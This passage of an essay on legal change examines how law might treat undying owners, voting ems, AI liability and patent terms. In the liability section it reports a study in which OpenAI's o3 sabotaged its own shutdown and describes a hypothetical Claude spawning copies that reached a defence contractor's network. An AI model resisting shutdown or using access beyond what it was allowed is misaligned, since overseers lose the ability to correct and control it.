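Most opinions are also more stable than views on same-sex marriage. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared 483 attitudes in the same survey and found that this one changed most, with support rising from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. The median attitude changed by about five points. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives a more typical example. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. By 2019 only a quarter did, but people in any given birth cohort had almost the same views as in 1972. If younger cohorts had not replaced older ones, a law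 banning such books would have kept nearly all its support.

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly give similar but less clear evidence. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested 183 attitudes and habits and found that the results fitted settled views somewhat better than continual updating. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that such surveys cover only a few years, and that longer ones show people changing after major events in their lives. An em that lived for centuries might go through many such events. When Pew asked people in 2013 why they had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, about a third said they knew someone who was gay, according to The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*.

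The legal change itself depended on both processes. Anthony Kennedy ruled against gay plaintiffs as an appeals judge, but he later wrote all four of the Supreme Court's main decisions in favour of gay rights, including the 2015 marriage decision. He joined the Court only because Lewis Powell retired and the Senate rejected Robert Bork, who, as Rosenfeld notes, never softened his opposition to gay rights. If judges served for life and never died, there might be no vacancy for someone like Kennedy, so a legislature would have a strong reason to appoint them for fixed terms.

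### Owners that never die

Law has dealt with owners that do not die for centuries. In medieval England, most landholders held their land from a lord. The lord collected a payment when an heir took over from a landholder who had died, often kept the land's profits while the heir was a child, and took the land back if there was no heir. Monasteries did not die, so a lord lost all this income when someone gave land to one. Lawyers called this kind of ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand".

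In 1279, Edward I's Statute of Mortmain banned religious bodies from acquiring more land. The English Church had by then been collecting land for more than six centuries. Donors found ways around the ban. Some arranged for a monastery to sue them for the land and then let it win, until Parliament restricted such lawsuits in 1285. Others gave land to trustees who held it for the monastery's benefit, until Parliament extended the ban to these arrangements in 1391. The king also sold licences exempting particular gifts. The monasteries kept what they already owned until Henry VIII confiscated it between 1536 and 1540.

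Private families similarly wanted to keep an estate together for ever by dictating who would inherit it in each generation. Judges limited this with the *rule against perpetuities*, which grew out of a 1682 case about the Duke of Norfolk's family. Under the traditional rule, a future interest in property is invalid unless it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was created. In practice, this allowed a family trust to control property for about a century.

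The time limit under the rule against perpetuities depends on when people die. If a court accepted an undying em as the "someone alive", the period might never end, even though the wording of the law had not changed. England avoided this problem by accident in 2009, when an Act replaced the traditional period with a fixed 125 years for most new trusts. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as 125,000 years.

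In 1797 the merchant Peter Thellusson left about £600,000 in a trust that was to reinvest all its income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. People feared that the fund would grow large enough to dominate the economy. In 1800 Parliament limited such trusts in future wills, but judges upheld Thellusson's. By the time his descendants received the money in the 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had used up most of the growth.

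Many American states have instead loosened their limits on how long trusts can last. South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts in 1983. In 1986, Congress taxed gifts that skip a generation but exempted the first $1 million from each donor. A trust that used the exemption could pass its growing wealth to every later generation free of that tax for as long as state law let the trust continue. Banks and trust lawyers lobbied for repeal, and more than half of the states now allow trusts to last for centuries or forever. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that by 2003 about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule.

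Nevada's constitution forbids perpetuities, and its voters refused to remove the ban in 2002. In 2005, the legislature still allowed trusts to last 365 years.

So legislatures do restrain undying owners, but mainly when those owners cost powerful people money, as the monasteries cost the king and his lords. They do so less reliably when the harm falls on future generations and other places are competing for the owners' business. Unlike land, a trust fund can move to South Dakota, and a digital actor could move even more easily, so a state that limited the wealth of undying ems might lose them to its neighbours.

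Founders who do not die could also make old trusts more flexible. The chapter *Rules* in Hanson's book points out that people could ask archived or retired ems what they wanted. Courts now have to guess what a dead donor would have thought of new circumstances, but they could instead start up a copy of the donor and ask. The donor might agree to a change, or might refuse one that a court would otherwise have allowed.

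### Voting by copies

Suppose a city has a million human voters and decides that every em may vote too. One em starts copying itself, and its copies do the same, so their number doubles every day. There are 1,024 of them after ten days, 524,288 after 19 days, and 1,048,576 after 20. If they all vote the same way, they can then outvote the humans in every election.

On day 19 the copies would have only about a third of the votes, so humans who waited for the threat to become obvious would have one day left to change the rule. Even the USA PATRIOT Act took three days to become law. After day 20, the copies could block any attempt to take away their votes, so in this example the first rule on who can vote decides every later election. If the city had instead given votes only to humans, humans would have kept deciding who else could vote.

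Denying copies the vote would be easier to reverse than granting it. Electorates have often admitted people they once excluded, as male voters and politicians did when they gave women the vote. Taking votes away from a majority is much harder, but Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that was designed to disenfranchise Black men, although most of the state's people were Black. White politicians could do this because violence and fraud had already kept many Black voters from the polls. Copies that controlled a city's elections could likewise lose power to humans who controlled its police or electricity.

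Copies also need hardware, which limits how long they can keep doubling every day. If the number of copies could grow only as fast as Hanson's em economy, one em would take about 20 months to become a million. But an em that wanted only votes could run its copies very slowly and cheaply, since Hanson expects the cost of running an em to fall in proportion to its speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. The table shows how many votes the same hardware could produce under three rules.

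| How the clan uses the hardware | One vote per em | Votes in proportion to speed | One vote per clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 em at 1,000 times human speed | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 ems at human speed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million ems at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

This helps explain why Hanson thinks one vote per em works badly but votes weighted by speed might be feasible. Under speed weighting, a clan gains no votes by dividing its hardware among more copies, but it does by buying more hardware, so votes would roughly follow spending. Officials would also have to check how fast every em was running, which Hanson says would require intrusive monitoring. Humans would have little reason to adopt the rule, because 1,000 ems at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as the city's million people.

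One vote per clan would remove the incentive to make copies for votes. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copying, which would make the rule easier to enforce. But a clan with one member would have as much voting power as a clan with a billion.

English landowners once multiplied votes in a similar way. In county elections a man could vote if he owned land worth 40 shillings a year, so landowners divided their estates into small plots and transferred them to men who would vote as instructed. Parliament declared such transfers void in 1696, but the practice continued into the nineteenth century. In the 1840s, campaigners against grain tariffs openly urged their supporters to buy plots to qualify. It was hard to prove why someone had bought land, and it might be just as hard to prove that an em had made copies for their votes rather than their work.

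### Coalitions of copies

Clan members would find it easy to act together. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even their identical twins, and expects clans to discourage arguments between members. He thinks the resulting coalitions of clans could make both lobbying and political change expensive.

Suppose three clans each have a third of a city's votes and must divide $90 million of revenue. Clans A and B agree to take $45 million each. Clan C then offers B $50 million and keeps $40 million, so B switches sides. A can then win C over with an equal split, which leaves B with nothing and ready to make its own offer. No division is stable, because some pair of clans can always do better by excluding the third. Anyone who wanted a different law would need to win over one of these coalitions and get the law passed before the coalition broke up.

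The law on matters outside these bargains might therefore stay the same for a long time, while taxes and subsidies changed constantly. But a united clan could also speed up reform, because an argument that persuaded one member might persuade millions of others who thought alike. Human campaigners have to win over voters who think in very different ways.

Hanson's *Rules* suggests that em law may need stronger safeguards to keep such coalitions out of legal decisions. It says some existing rules already serve this purpose, such as those that keep hearsay out of court. More protection for judges would make it harder for a dominant coalition to rewrite the law through the courts, but it could also preserve early precedents set by the first judges, whom particular clans had chosen.

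### The ageing of emulated minds

Ems might have their own form of generational turnover. Hanson argues that brains, like other complex systems, become less flexible as they adapt to a particular environment, so within a few subjective centuries an em could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years pass in about 110 days, so six or seven working lives would fit into the two-year em era. Nobody has observed a human mind near that age, so the estimate of a few centuries is a guess.

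The younger ems might not bring new ideas. A clan could replace a tired worker with a fresh copy from its archive, made when that person was younger. The new worker would learn quickly but might start with the old one's values. Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones to be of young people who learn better, so some successors would differ more. Even so, he thinks about 1,000 clans would earn most of the wages, so new opinions would come from a narrow source.

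An em that lost its work could still keep most of its share of the economy's wealth. If a subjective year costs the same at any speed, an em that retires to human speed spreads that cost over a calendar year. In Hanson's scenario, the economy would double about 12 times in that year. If the em retired with savings equal to one subjective year's running costs, and its investments grew as fast as the economy, it could pay those costs monthly and end the year with about 3,750 times its original savings. Its share of the economy's wealth would then be 92% of what it was at retirement. Working ems would earn little more than their running costs, so few could save enough to catch up.

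Hanson expects indefinite lifespans to make wealth more unequal. But he expects wages to take a larger share of income than they do now, which would leave less for investors. A slow retiree would be exposed to every war and financial crash during its long calendar life, and its trustees could be as careless as Thellusson's.

Whether retired ems kept their political power would depend on the voting rule. Human pensioners keep their votes and use them. In 2020, 76% of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. If each em had one vote, retirees would do even better. A thousand of them at human speed would cost no more to run than one em working at 1,000 times that speed, so they could soon outnumber the workforce and protect the laws they had grown up with. If votes were weighted by speed, an em that slowed from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would lose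 99.9% of its voting power. A rich retiree could buy that power back by running fast just before an election, unless officials measured its average speed over a much longer period.

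## Liability for harm

Few laws would matter more to a clan or company with a million copies at work than the law of *liability*, which determines who must pay when a copy injures somebody. Liability compensates victims, and it deters carelessness because people who expect to pay for accidents spend money to prevent them. Under negligence, they pay only if they were careless, while under *strict liability* they pay even if they were careful.

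Baharad (2024) points out in *Reliability Insurance* that liability also benefits the people who might cause harm. Patients can trust a surgeon more readily if a botched operation would cost her money. Liability insurance weakens that reassurance because the insurer pays instead.

The forum post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* gives the example of steam trains, whose sparks sometimes set fire to farmers' crops. A ban would prevent the fires, but it would also stop the trains, even if they were worth far more than the crops. A railway that has to pay for the damage can keep running if it earns enough to cover it.

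Liability also affects what people invent. Eckardt, in *Explaining Legal Change from an Evolutionary Economics Perspective*, argues that producers who bear the cost of accidents have a reason to make their technology safer, while victims who bear it have a reason to buy protection. For example, a railway that pays for crops burnt by sparks might fit spark catchers to its engines, while farmers who bear the loss might leave a strip of bare earth beside the track.

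The first liability rule for digital actors could therefore matter long after the first accidents, because some businesses would soon have a reason to oppose changing it. If owners had to pay for every harm, developers would invest in safer agents and insurers would build a business selling liability insurance. If victims bore the loss, developers might build cheap agents that were profitable only under that rule.

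### How accident law followed industry

In 1842 Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, ruled that a railway owed nothing to Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver who had lost a hand because a colleague set a switch wrongly. Shaw reasoned that Farwell's wages already paid him for the risk. In 1850 Shaw ruled against a man who had lost the use of an eye when a neighbour, trying to separate two fighting dogs, hit him with a stick. The victim had to prove that the neighbour had not taken ordinary care. American judges applied the same test to railways.

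The historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges had in effect made accident victims subsidise industry. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, disagreed after reading the nineteenth-century appeals from California and New Hampshire. He found that courts often sided with injured passengers and strangers, though workers like Farwell did badly.

Prussia adopted strict liability for railways almost as soon as it had one. Its Railway Act of 3 November 1838 came days after the whole line from Berlin to Potsdam opened. A railway company had to pay for any injury or damage its trains caused, unless it could prove that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event was responsible. The inherent danger of railways was not a defence. The rule does not seem to have held back investment much, since the German states had nearly 6,000 kilometres of track by 1850.

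A descendant of that rule still applies to German railways. But the German civil code of 1900 kept fault as the general principle, so legislators have added strict liability for one type of machine at a time, for cars in 1909 and aircraft in 1922. This pattern fits what Eckardt calls a *legal paradigm*, the shared habits of thought that limit where lawyers look for solutions.

Eckardt traces legal change to the losses that new machines cause. Harm grows as more people use a machine and shrinks as engineers improve it. At first, the growth in use has the larger effect, so harm rises. People who lose money sue, and judges rule inconsistently because the problem is unfamiliar. Later, appeals make the rulings more consistent, so lawyers can predict them and more disputes settle out of court. Anyone unhappy with the result has to organise and lobby for a statute.

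This explains the German Empire's liability act of 1871 better than Prussia's of 1838. The 1871 act followed several mining disasters, including one near Dresden that killed 276 men, whereas Prussia passed its act when its railways were too new to have hurt many people.

Companies could copy digital actors so quickly that most of the harm would happen while judges still disagreed about liability. If a company runs ten times as many digital actors and halves the accident rate of each, accidents still rise fivefold.

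*Workers' compensation* eventually replaced the rule for injured workers in Ogburn's account of cultural lag. Under it, an employer pays a fixed amount for an injury at work regardless of fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue. Germany introduced it in 1884 and Britain in 1897. New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory law on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirt factory in Manhattan killed 146 people. Wisconsin and several other states passed laws that year, and nearly all states had one by 1920.

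The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that many employers supported the change. Courts and legislatures had been weakening employers' defences, and fixed payments were easier to insure than jury awards. Both sides have since had reasons to keep the bargain, and it has lasted for more than a century. Fishback also found that deaths in coal mines rose after the change, possibly because miners worked far from any supervisor and now had less to lose by taking risks.

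People injured by faulty products also had trouble suing anyone they had no contract with. In 1842 an English court ruled that a mail-coach driver could not sue the man who had failed to maintain the coach, because that man's contract was with the Postmaster General. American courts followed this rule for decades, with exceptions for things like mislabelled poison. Then a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and threw him from the car. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with MacPherson. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick still owed him reasonable care, because a badly made car would obviously endanger whoever drove it.

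MacPherson still had to prove negligence. In 1963 California's supreme court dropped that requirement in the case of William Greenman, whose combination power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead. The court held that a manufacturer had to pay for injuries caused by its defective products, however careful it had been. Most states adopted some version of this rule within about 15 years.

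Judges made both changes without waiting for a statute, which supports Dickinson's confidence in common law. But the old rule on contracts had lasted 74 years by 1916, and some states kept it for decades more.

### Two protections for new industries

Congress sometimes protects a new industry from liability, and the protection can stay in place after the industry has grown up.

In 1957 insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident could do up to $7 billion of property damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators bought the $60 million of insurance, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody had to pay more than that. The Act was meant to last ten years while insurers gained experience, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly. The most recent renewal, in 2024, extended it to the end of 2065, so it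 may last 108 years.

The Act's supporters say that nobody would have built commercial reactors without it, that it guarantees victims a large fund, and that operators give up most of their legal defences in a serious accident. The fund has also changed a great deal. Since 1975 every operator has been required to contribute if any reactor has an accident, and the total is now about $16 billion, nearly all of it from industry.

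Critics call the cap a subsidy that gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, but that figure depends on a severe accident being very unlikely. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation alone for the Fukushima disaster at about $70 billion, more than four times the American fund. The original reason for the cap was that insurers had no experience with reactors. They now have nearly 70 years of it, so the case for keeping the cap has to depend on the size of the worst accidents.

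The other protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. In 1995 a New York judge had ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it removed some offensive messages and so acted like a publisher. Four years earlier, a rival that did not review users' posts had escaped liability. The two rulings gave services a reason not to remove anything. Section 230 ended that incentive by barring anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write.

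An appeals court soon read this broadly. Somebody had posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, listing Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. He received death threats for weeks. In 1997 the court held that America Online did not have to pay him, even though he had told the company about the posts.

Defenders of Section 230 say that without it websites would delete any post that drew a complaint, true or not, and that small sites could not afford to check everything. Critics reply that it leaves victims with nobody to sue. In one case, a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send about 1,100 strangers to the man's home and workplace, and the courts dismissed the man's claims against Grindr. Congress wrote the section for a young industry, and it now protects some of the largest companies in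 the world. In the section's first 29 years, Congress made only one large exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018.

The cap on nuclear liability survived even though it had an expiry date, as did Section 230, which had none. An industry of fast digital actors could stop needing such protection within months.

Section 230 may also matter directly for AI, because a chatbot produces its own text. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it should not protect such text. By the end of 2025, no appeals court had decided whether it does.

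### Which copy is the defendant

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man in 2030 who lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and a mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The records show that something identifying itself as a build of Claude approved the connection. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and none of the surviving ones can be matched to that build. It is hard to tell even how many AI agents took part.

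Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for agents. *Thin identity* connects each action to a person or company that a victim could sue, much as banks must check who their customers are. *Thick identity* distinguishes agents by their goals, so that a penalty can influence the one that did the harm. They think law needs both, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or check everything an agent does. Similarly, if the law could punish only Walmart when one of its employees committed murder, it would deter very few such murders.

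They explain thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy whenever either succeeds, one can accept the punishment while the other keeps the profits. A court would have to treat them as two people in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could be in either position.

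There is a little evidence about how AI models treat their own copies. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend something like self-interest to their copies. But other small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected the results, and newer models may differ.

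Their solution is the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, disclose its owners in a public register, and sign every transaction with a digital key. Making the owners traceable would establish thin identity. Thick identity would develop more gradually. To keep the resources it needed for its goals, the agent controlling the key would share control only with agents whose goals matched. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would run out of money.

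This depends on the A-corp having enough to lose. An A-corp with $10,000 that causes $1 million of harm loses only $10,000. In the 1960s a New York taxi owner named Carlton split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one of the cabs ran over a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that dividing the business this way was not enough to make Carlton pay personally. The owner of an A-corp could set up a new one for each risky job, much faster than Carlton could set up a company.

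On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents. The companies would use their assets to pay for any harm they cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (Arbel et al., CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) objects that the bill does not provide for a registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might be unable to find out which company's agents were responsible.

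Others would avoid treating AI as a defendant. Abbott and Sarch (2019) argue against punishing AI systems and prefer laws aimed at people, with wider civil liability. The law firm Jones Walker describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to attribute an AI system's conduct to its developers, deployers or users without making it a legal person. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that present law places duties only on persons. An AI agent that is not a person has no laws to break, so a demand that it obey the law has no clear meaning until legislators give it duties.

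When one company runs all the copies, a victim can sue the company without working out how many copies there are. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer.

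Counting copies matters more when they work for different users or create others. Blycha and colleagues note that an agent can now create further agents without registration or any record of the authority they act under. A person responsible for one agent may already be unable to follow what it does, and would also have to supervise every agent it creates. A court applying negligence would have to decide how much supervision was reasonable when full supervision was impossible.

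Ems would raise the problem differently, because an em might own property and have no employer to sue. When someone on a mailing list asked whether all of a person's duplicates should be punished for a crime one of them committed, Hanson (2001) replied that they clearly should not if they had split so long ago that the original could not have foreseen and prevented the crime. If the original could have prevented it, he thought the question was open, and that the case for punishing another duplicate was stronger if that duplicate was easier to find.

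Suppose a copy that owns $10,000 steals $1 million and has a 1% chance of being caught. If it would lose everything it owns when caught, its expected penalty is $100. If investigators have a 50% chance of identifying its clan, and the clan must pay $5 million, the clan's expected penalty is $2.5 million. The clan would then have a strong reason to watch its members. Medieval England similarly grouped men into *tithings* of about ten and fined the group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime.

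Group liability would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. Hanson's test reduces that unfairness, but judges would need to know whether "long ago" meant calendar or subjective time, because two fast ems that split last week could have experienced years apart.

### One fault in ten thousand copies

Suppose an AI agent has a fault that causes $1 million of harm once in every million tasks. A human worker with the same fault who did 5,000 tasks a year would cause one accident in 200 years on average, so people might never notice the fault. But if a company runs 10,000 copies of the agent, each doing 1,000 tasks a day, the copies will do ten million tasks and cause ten accidents a day. If the company changes nothing while a legislature takes two years to reform the law, the copies will cause about 7,300 accidents and $7.3 billion of harm.

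Ten accidents a day would also make the fault easier to discover. If the company corrected every copy after 30 days, there would be only about 300 accidents. An existing liability rule could encourage that correction without a new statute, because the company's expected bill would grow by $10 million a day from the start.

That incentive ends once the company owes more than it has. If the company is worth $500 million, this happens after 50 days, and further accidents cost its owners nothing. Most of the later victims would receive little, even if they all won in court.

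Insurance could help pay damages, but copies are harder to insure than people. If 10,000 workers each have an independent 1% chance of a dangerous habit, about 100 will have it, and an insurer can plan for that number. If 10,000 copies share a 1% chance of a fault, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but an insurer covering the copies must be able to pay for all 10,000 at once.

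Evidence of harm by an agent could also disappear long before the time limit for suing ends. In England a person usually has three years to sue over an injury, and American states mostly allow one to six. These *limitation periods* protect defendants from old claims whose evidence has disappeared. But an agent may exist for only a few seconds, and a company can delete the agent's records the same day.

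An em running at 1,000 times human speed could face a claim over something it did nearly 3,000 subjective years earlier, before most of its present clan existed. In Hanson's scenario, the em era would end before the limitation period expired. Shortening the period to suit ems would be unfair to humans, who might need months to discover their injuries. Legislators could keep the present limits for human victims and require operators to preserve their agents' records for as long as a claim was possible.

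### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbours

A company might be able to catch the fault by inspecting its agents every day. Whether it inspects them depends on the cost of inspection and the liability rule. Under one such rule, a *safe harbour*, a company is protected from liability if it follows approved precautions. The table assumes that daily inspection would prevent all the accidents, that courts know its cost, and that the company can pay. It also assumes that the approved precautions were written before anyone knew about the fault and don't include daily inspection.

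| Rule | Inspection costs $4 million a day | Inspection costs $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Company inspects | No inspection; victims lose $10 million a day |
| Strict liability | Company inspects | No inspection; company pays $10 million a day |
| Safe harbour | No inspection; victims lose $10 million a day | No inspection; victims lose $10 million a day |

Negligence and strict liability both lead the company to carry out the cheap inspection. They differ when prevention costs more than the accidents. Under strict liability, the company has to add about $1 to the price of each task, and customers who value a task at less than the new price will stop buying. Under negligence, victims bear the cost of the accidents, so the company sells too many tasks.

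In practice, courts may not know what an inspection would have cost or what it would have found. Hanson prefers strict liability for this reason in his post *Foom Liability*. Courts judge car accidents by negligence because they know what careful driving looks like, but they apply strict liability to dynamite and pet tigers. "Foom" means an AI system improving itself so rapidly that it escapes its owners' control. Hanson is less worried about this than some people, but he wants a policy that works reasonably well whatever the risk.

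He expects every disaster of this kind to have many near misses, so he would make owners pay heavily for those. The damages *D* would be

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* counts how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm. Was the system improving itself, acting as an agent, or working on a wide range of tasks? Did it deceive people, change its values greatly, fight its owners for control, or steal other people's property? Did its owners monitor it negligently?

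With *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, a $1 million accident that met none of the conditions would cost $2 million. It would cost $8 million if it met two of them and $512 million if it met all eight. Hanson would also require insurance, so that owners could pay. He later added that much of the extra money should go to a wider group than the victims. The formula is easy to apply once a court has settled *N*, but deciding whether a system's values had "changed greatly" could take years.

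A LessWrong reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, says the idea first looked like a near-total ban on advanced AI but concludes that it is better than a pause. It proposes that the most ambitious AI companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The lower figure would cover the faulty agent's damage for 1,000 days but would not cover a catastrophe.

The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses that gap in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). If an AI system killed a million people, no company or insurer could pay the damages, so ordinary liability does nothing to deter such a disaster. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares advanced AI to wild animals and dynamite. Both propose *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss. Courts would impose them after smaller accidents, in proportion to the larger disaster those accidents could have been.

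Suppose one type of agent causes 100,000 accidents of $1 million each for every $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer could pay at most $10 billion. To cover the other $990 billion, courts would have to add $9.9 million in punitive damages to each smaller accident. Nobody could confidently estimate the number of accidents per catastrophe. The Supreme Court has also ruled, on constitutional grounds, that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Larger disasters would require far more than that, so this old ruling could block such awards.

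The forum post *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* warns against rushing into strict liability. It notes that civil cases normally end in a payment, which a rich enough company might accept as a cost of business. Another post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would make whoever deploys an AI system liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, including when liability depends on intent. That gives a victim an obvious defendant, but the deployer may be a small business that cannot inspect the model it rents.

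One advantage of negligence for a technology that changes quickly is that the duty to take reasonable care can require new precautions without anyone rewriting the rule. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges off New Jersey. Few tugs had radios then, but in 1932 the judge Learned Hand ruled that the owners were still at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A safe harbour that protected owners who carried a fixed list of equipment would have shielded them until someone added radios to the list.

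A safe harbour limits a company's liability if it follows a list of safety measures. This gives companies certainty, and the people who write the list may know more about safety than a jury. But a company that has paid to comply with the list will want to keep it, so safe harbours are the proposal most likely to turn early guesses into lasting rules.

LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) combines several of these proposals. It recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for risks too large to insure. It also recommends relaxing liability for technology that is demonstrably safer than what it replaces, as self-driving cars may prove to be. Compulsory insurance would make victims more likely to be compensated, but according to Baharad's argument, it would also make liability a weaker sign that a company was careful.

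### The law in 2026

In *Responsibility for AI*, Turner lists the existing laws that courts could apply to AI, including negligence, product liability, employers' liability for their staff, contracts and no-fault compensation. He finds difficulties with each because AI can act independently and unpredictably. In Europe, legislators have revised product liability law and left most of the rest unchanged.

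The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't make clear whether it covered software. The new one covers software, including AI systems, except for open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, through an update or because the system kept learning. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either.

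The directive limits claims to death, injury and damage to private property or data, so it would not cover a business that lost money because of a faulty agent. Only a *natural person* can claim compensation, which would probably exclude an em. Victims must sue within three years of learning of the damage, and usually within ten years of the product reaching the market. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which could affect cases into the mid-2030s. If software first sold in 2026 is copied in 2027, it may be unclear which rules apply to the copy.

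The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day in September 2022. The directive would have made negligence by an AI company easier to prove under national law. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that autumn. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on the law of each member state.

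The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. Senators introduced two opposing bills in 2025. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers a safe harbour when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

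Courts have started to apply older law. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driving software. It assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. In another Florida case, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued Character.AI, the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that her product liability claims could go ahead.

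Thompson expects cheaper lawsuits to make tort law change faster, but these cases also show how change can stall. The Tesla case took more than six years from crash to verdict, and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with the mother and several other families, before any appeals court could decide whether a chatbot is a product.

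## Patents and copyright

Like limitation periods, the terms of patents and copyrights are set in calendar years. A *patent* lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years from the application. *Copyright* lets an author stop other people from copying a book, song or computer program, in most countries until 50 or 70 years after the author's death. If legislators did not change these terms, an actor with a speed factor of 1,000 would experience a 20-year patent as lasting 20,000 years.

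### Why patents expire

*The Optimal Life of a Patent*, by the economist William Nordhaus, starts from the fact that information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. A company that spends $30 million developing a battery may never recover the money if rivals can copy it a month later. A patent lets the company charge a high price for a while, but some people who would have bought the battery at a competitive price then go without it.

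Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate his model in a simple form. A patent lasts *t* years and the invention is useful for *T* years, so the company has a monopoly for *L* years, where *L* is the shorter of the two. If research costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and the monopoly earns *π* a year, the company goes ahead only if

*p* × *L* × *π* ≥ *c*.

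Society's gain, including the company's profit, is then

*p* × [*L* × *m* + (*T* − *L*) × *w*] − *c*,

where *m* is the invention's yearly value at the monopoly price and *w* its yearly value at the competitive price. The best patent term makes the total gain from all possible inventions as large as possible.

The table applies these formulas to three hypothetical products that cost $10 million, $20 million and $30 million to develop and are certain to work. Each would earn a monopolist $2 million a year. Each is worth $3 million a year to society under monopoly and $4 million under competition.

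| Patent term | Products developed if useful for 30 years | Total gain | Products developed if useful for 10 years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | $105 million | 1 | $25 million |
| 10 years | 2 | $190 million | 2 | $30 million |
| 15 years | 3 | $255 million | 2 | $30 million |
| 20 years | 3 | $240 million | 2 | $30 million |

If the products are useful for 30 years, a 15-year patent is the best of the four. Five more years would cost the public $15 million and bring no new product. If the products are useful for only ten years, lengthening the patent beyond ten years has no effect, because the company already keeps its monopoly until the product is obsolete and the public never gets the competitive price.

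### What faster innovation would change

Faster innovation makes products obsolete sooner. In the table, that makes a long patent pointless but not harmful. But the model treats each invention separately, and Scherer (2015) criticises it in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection* for ignoring how inventions build on each other. If engineers improved a battery every week, more than 1,000 successive improvements could need permission from the holder of the original 20-year patent. Cheaper research is another reason for shorter patents. If AI researchers cut the cost of the third product from $30 million to $3 million, an 18-month monopoly would cover that cost.

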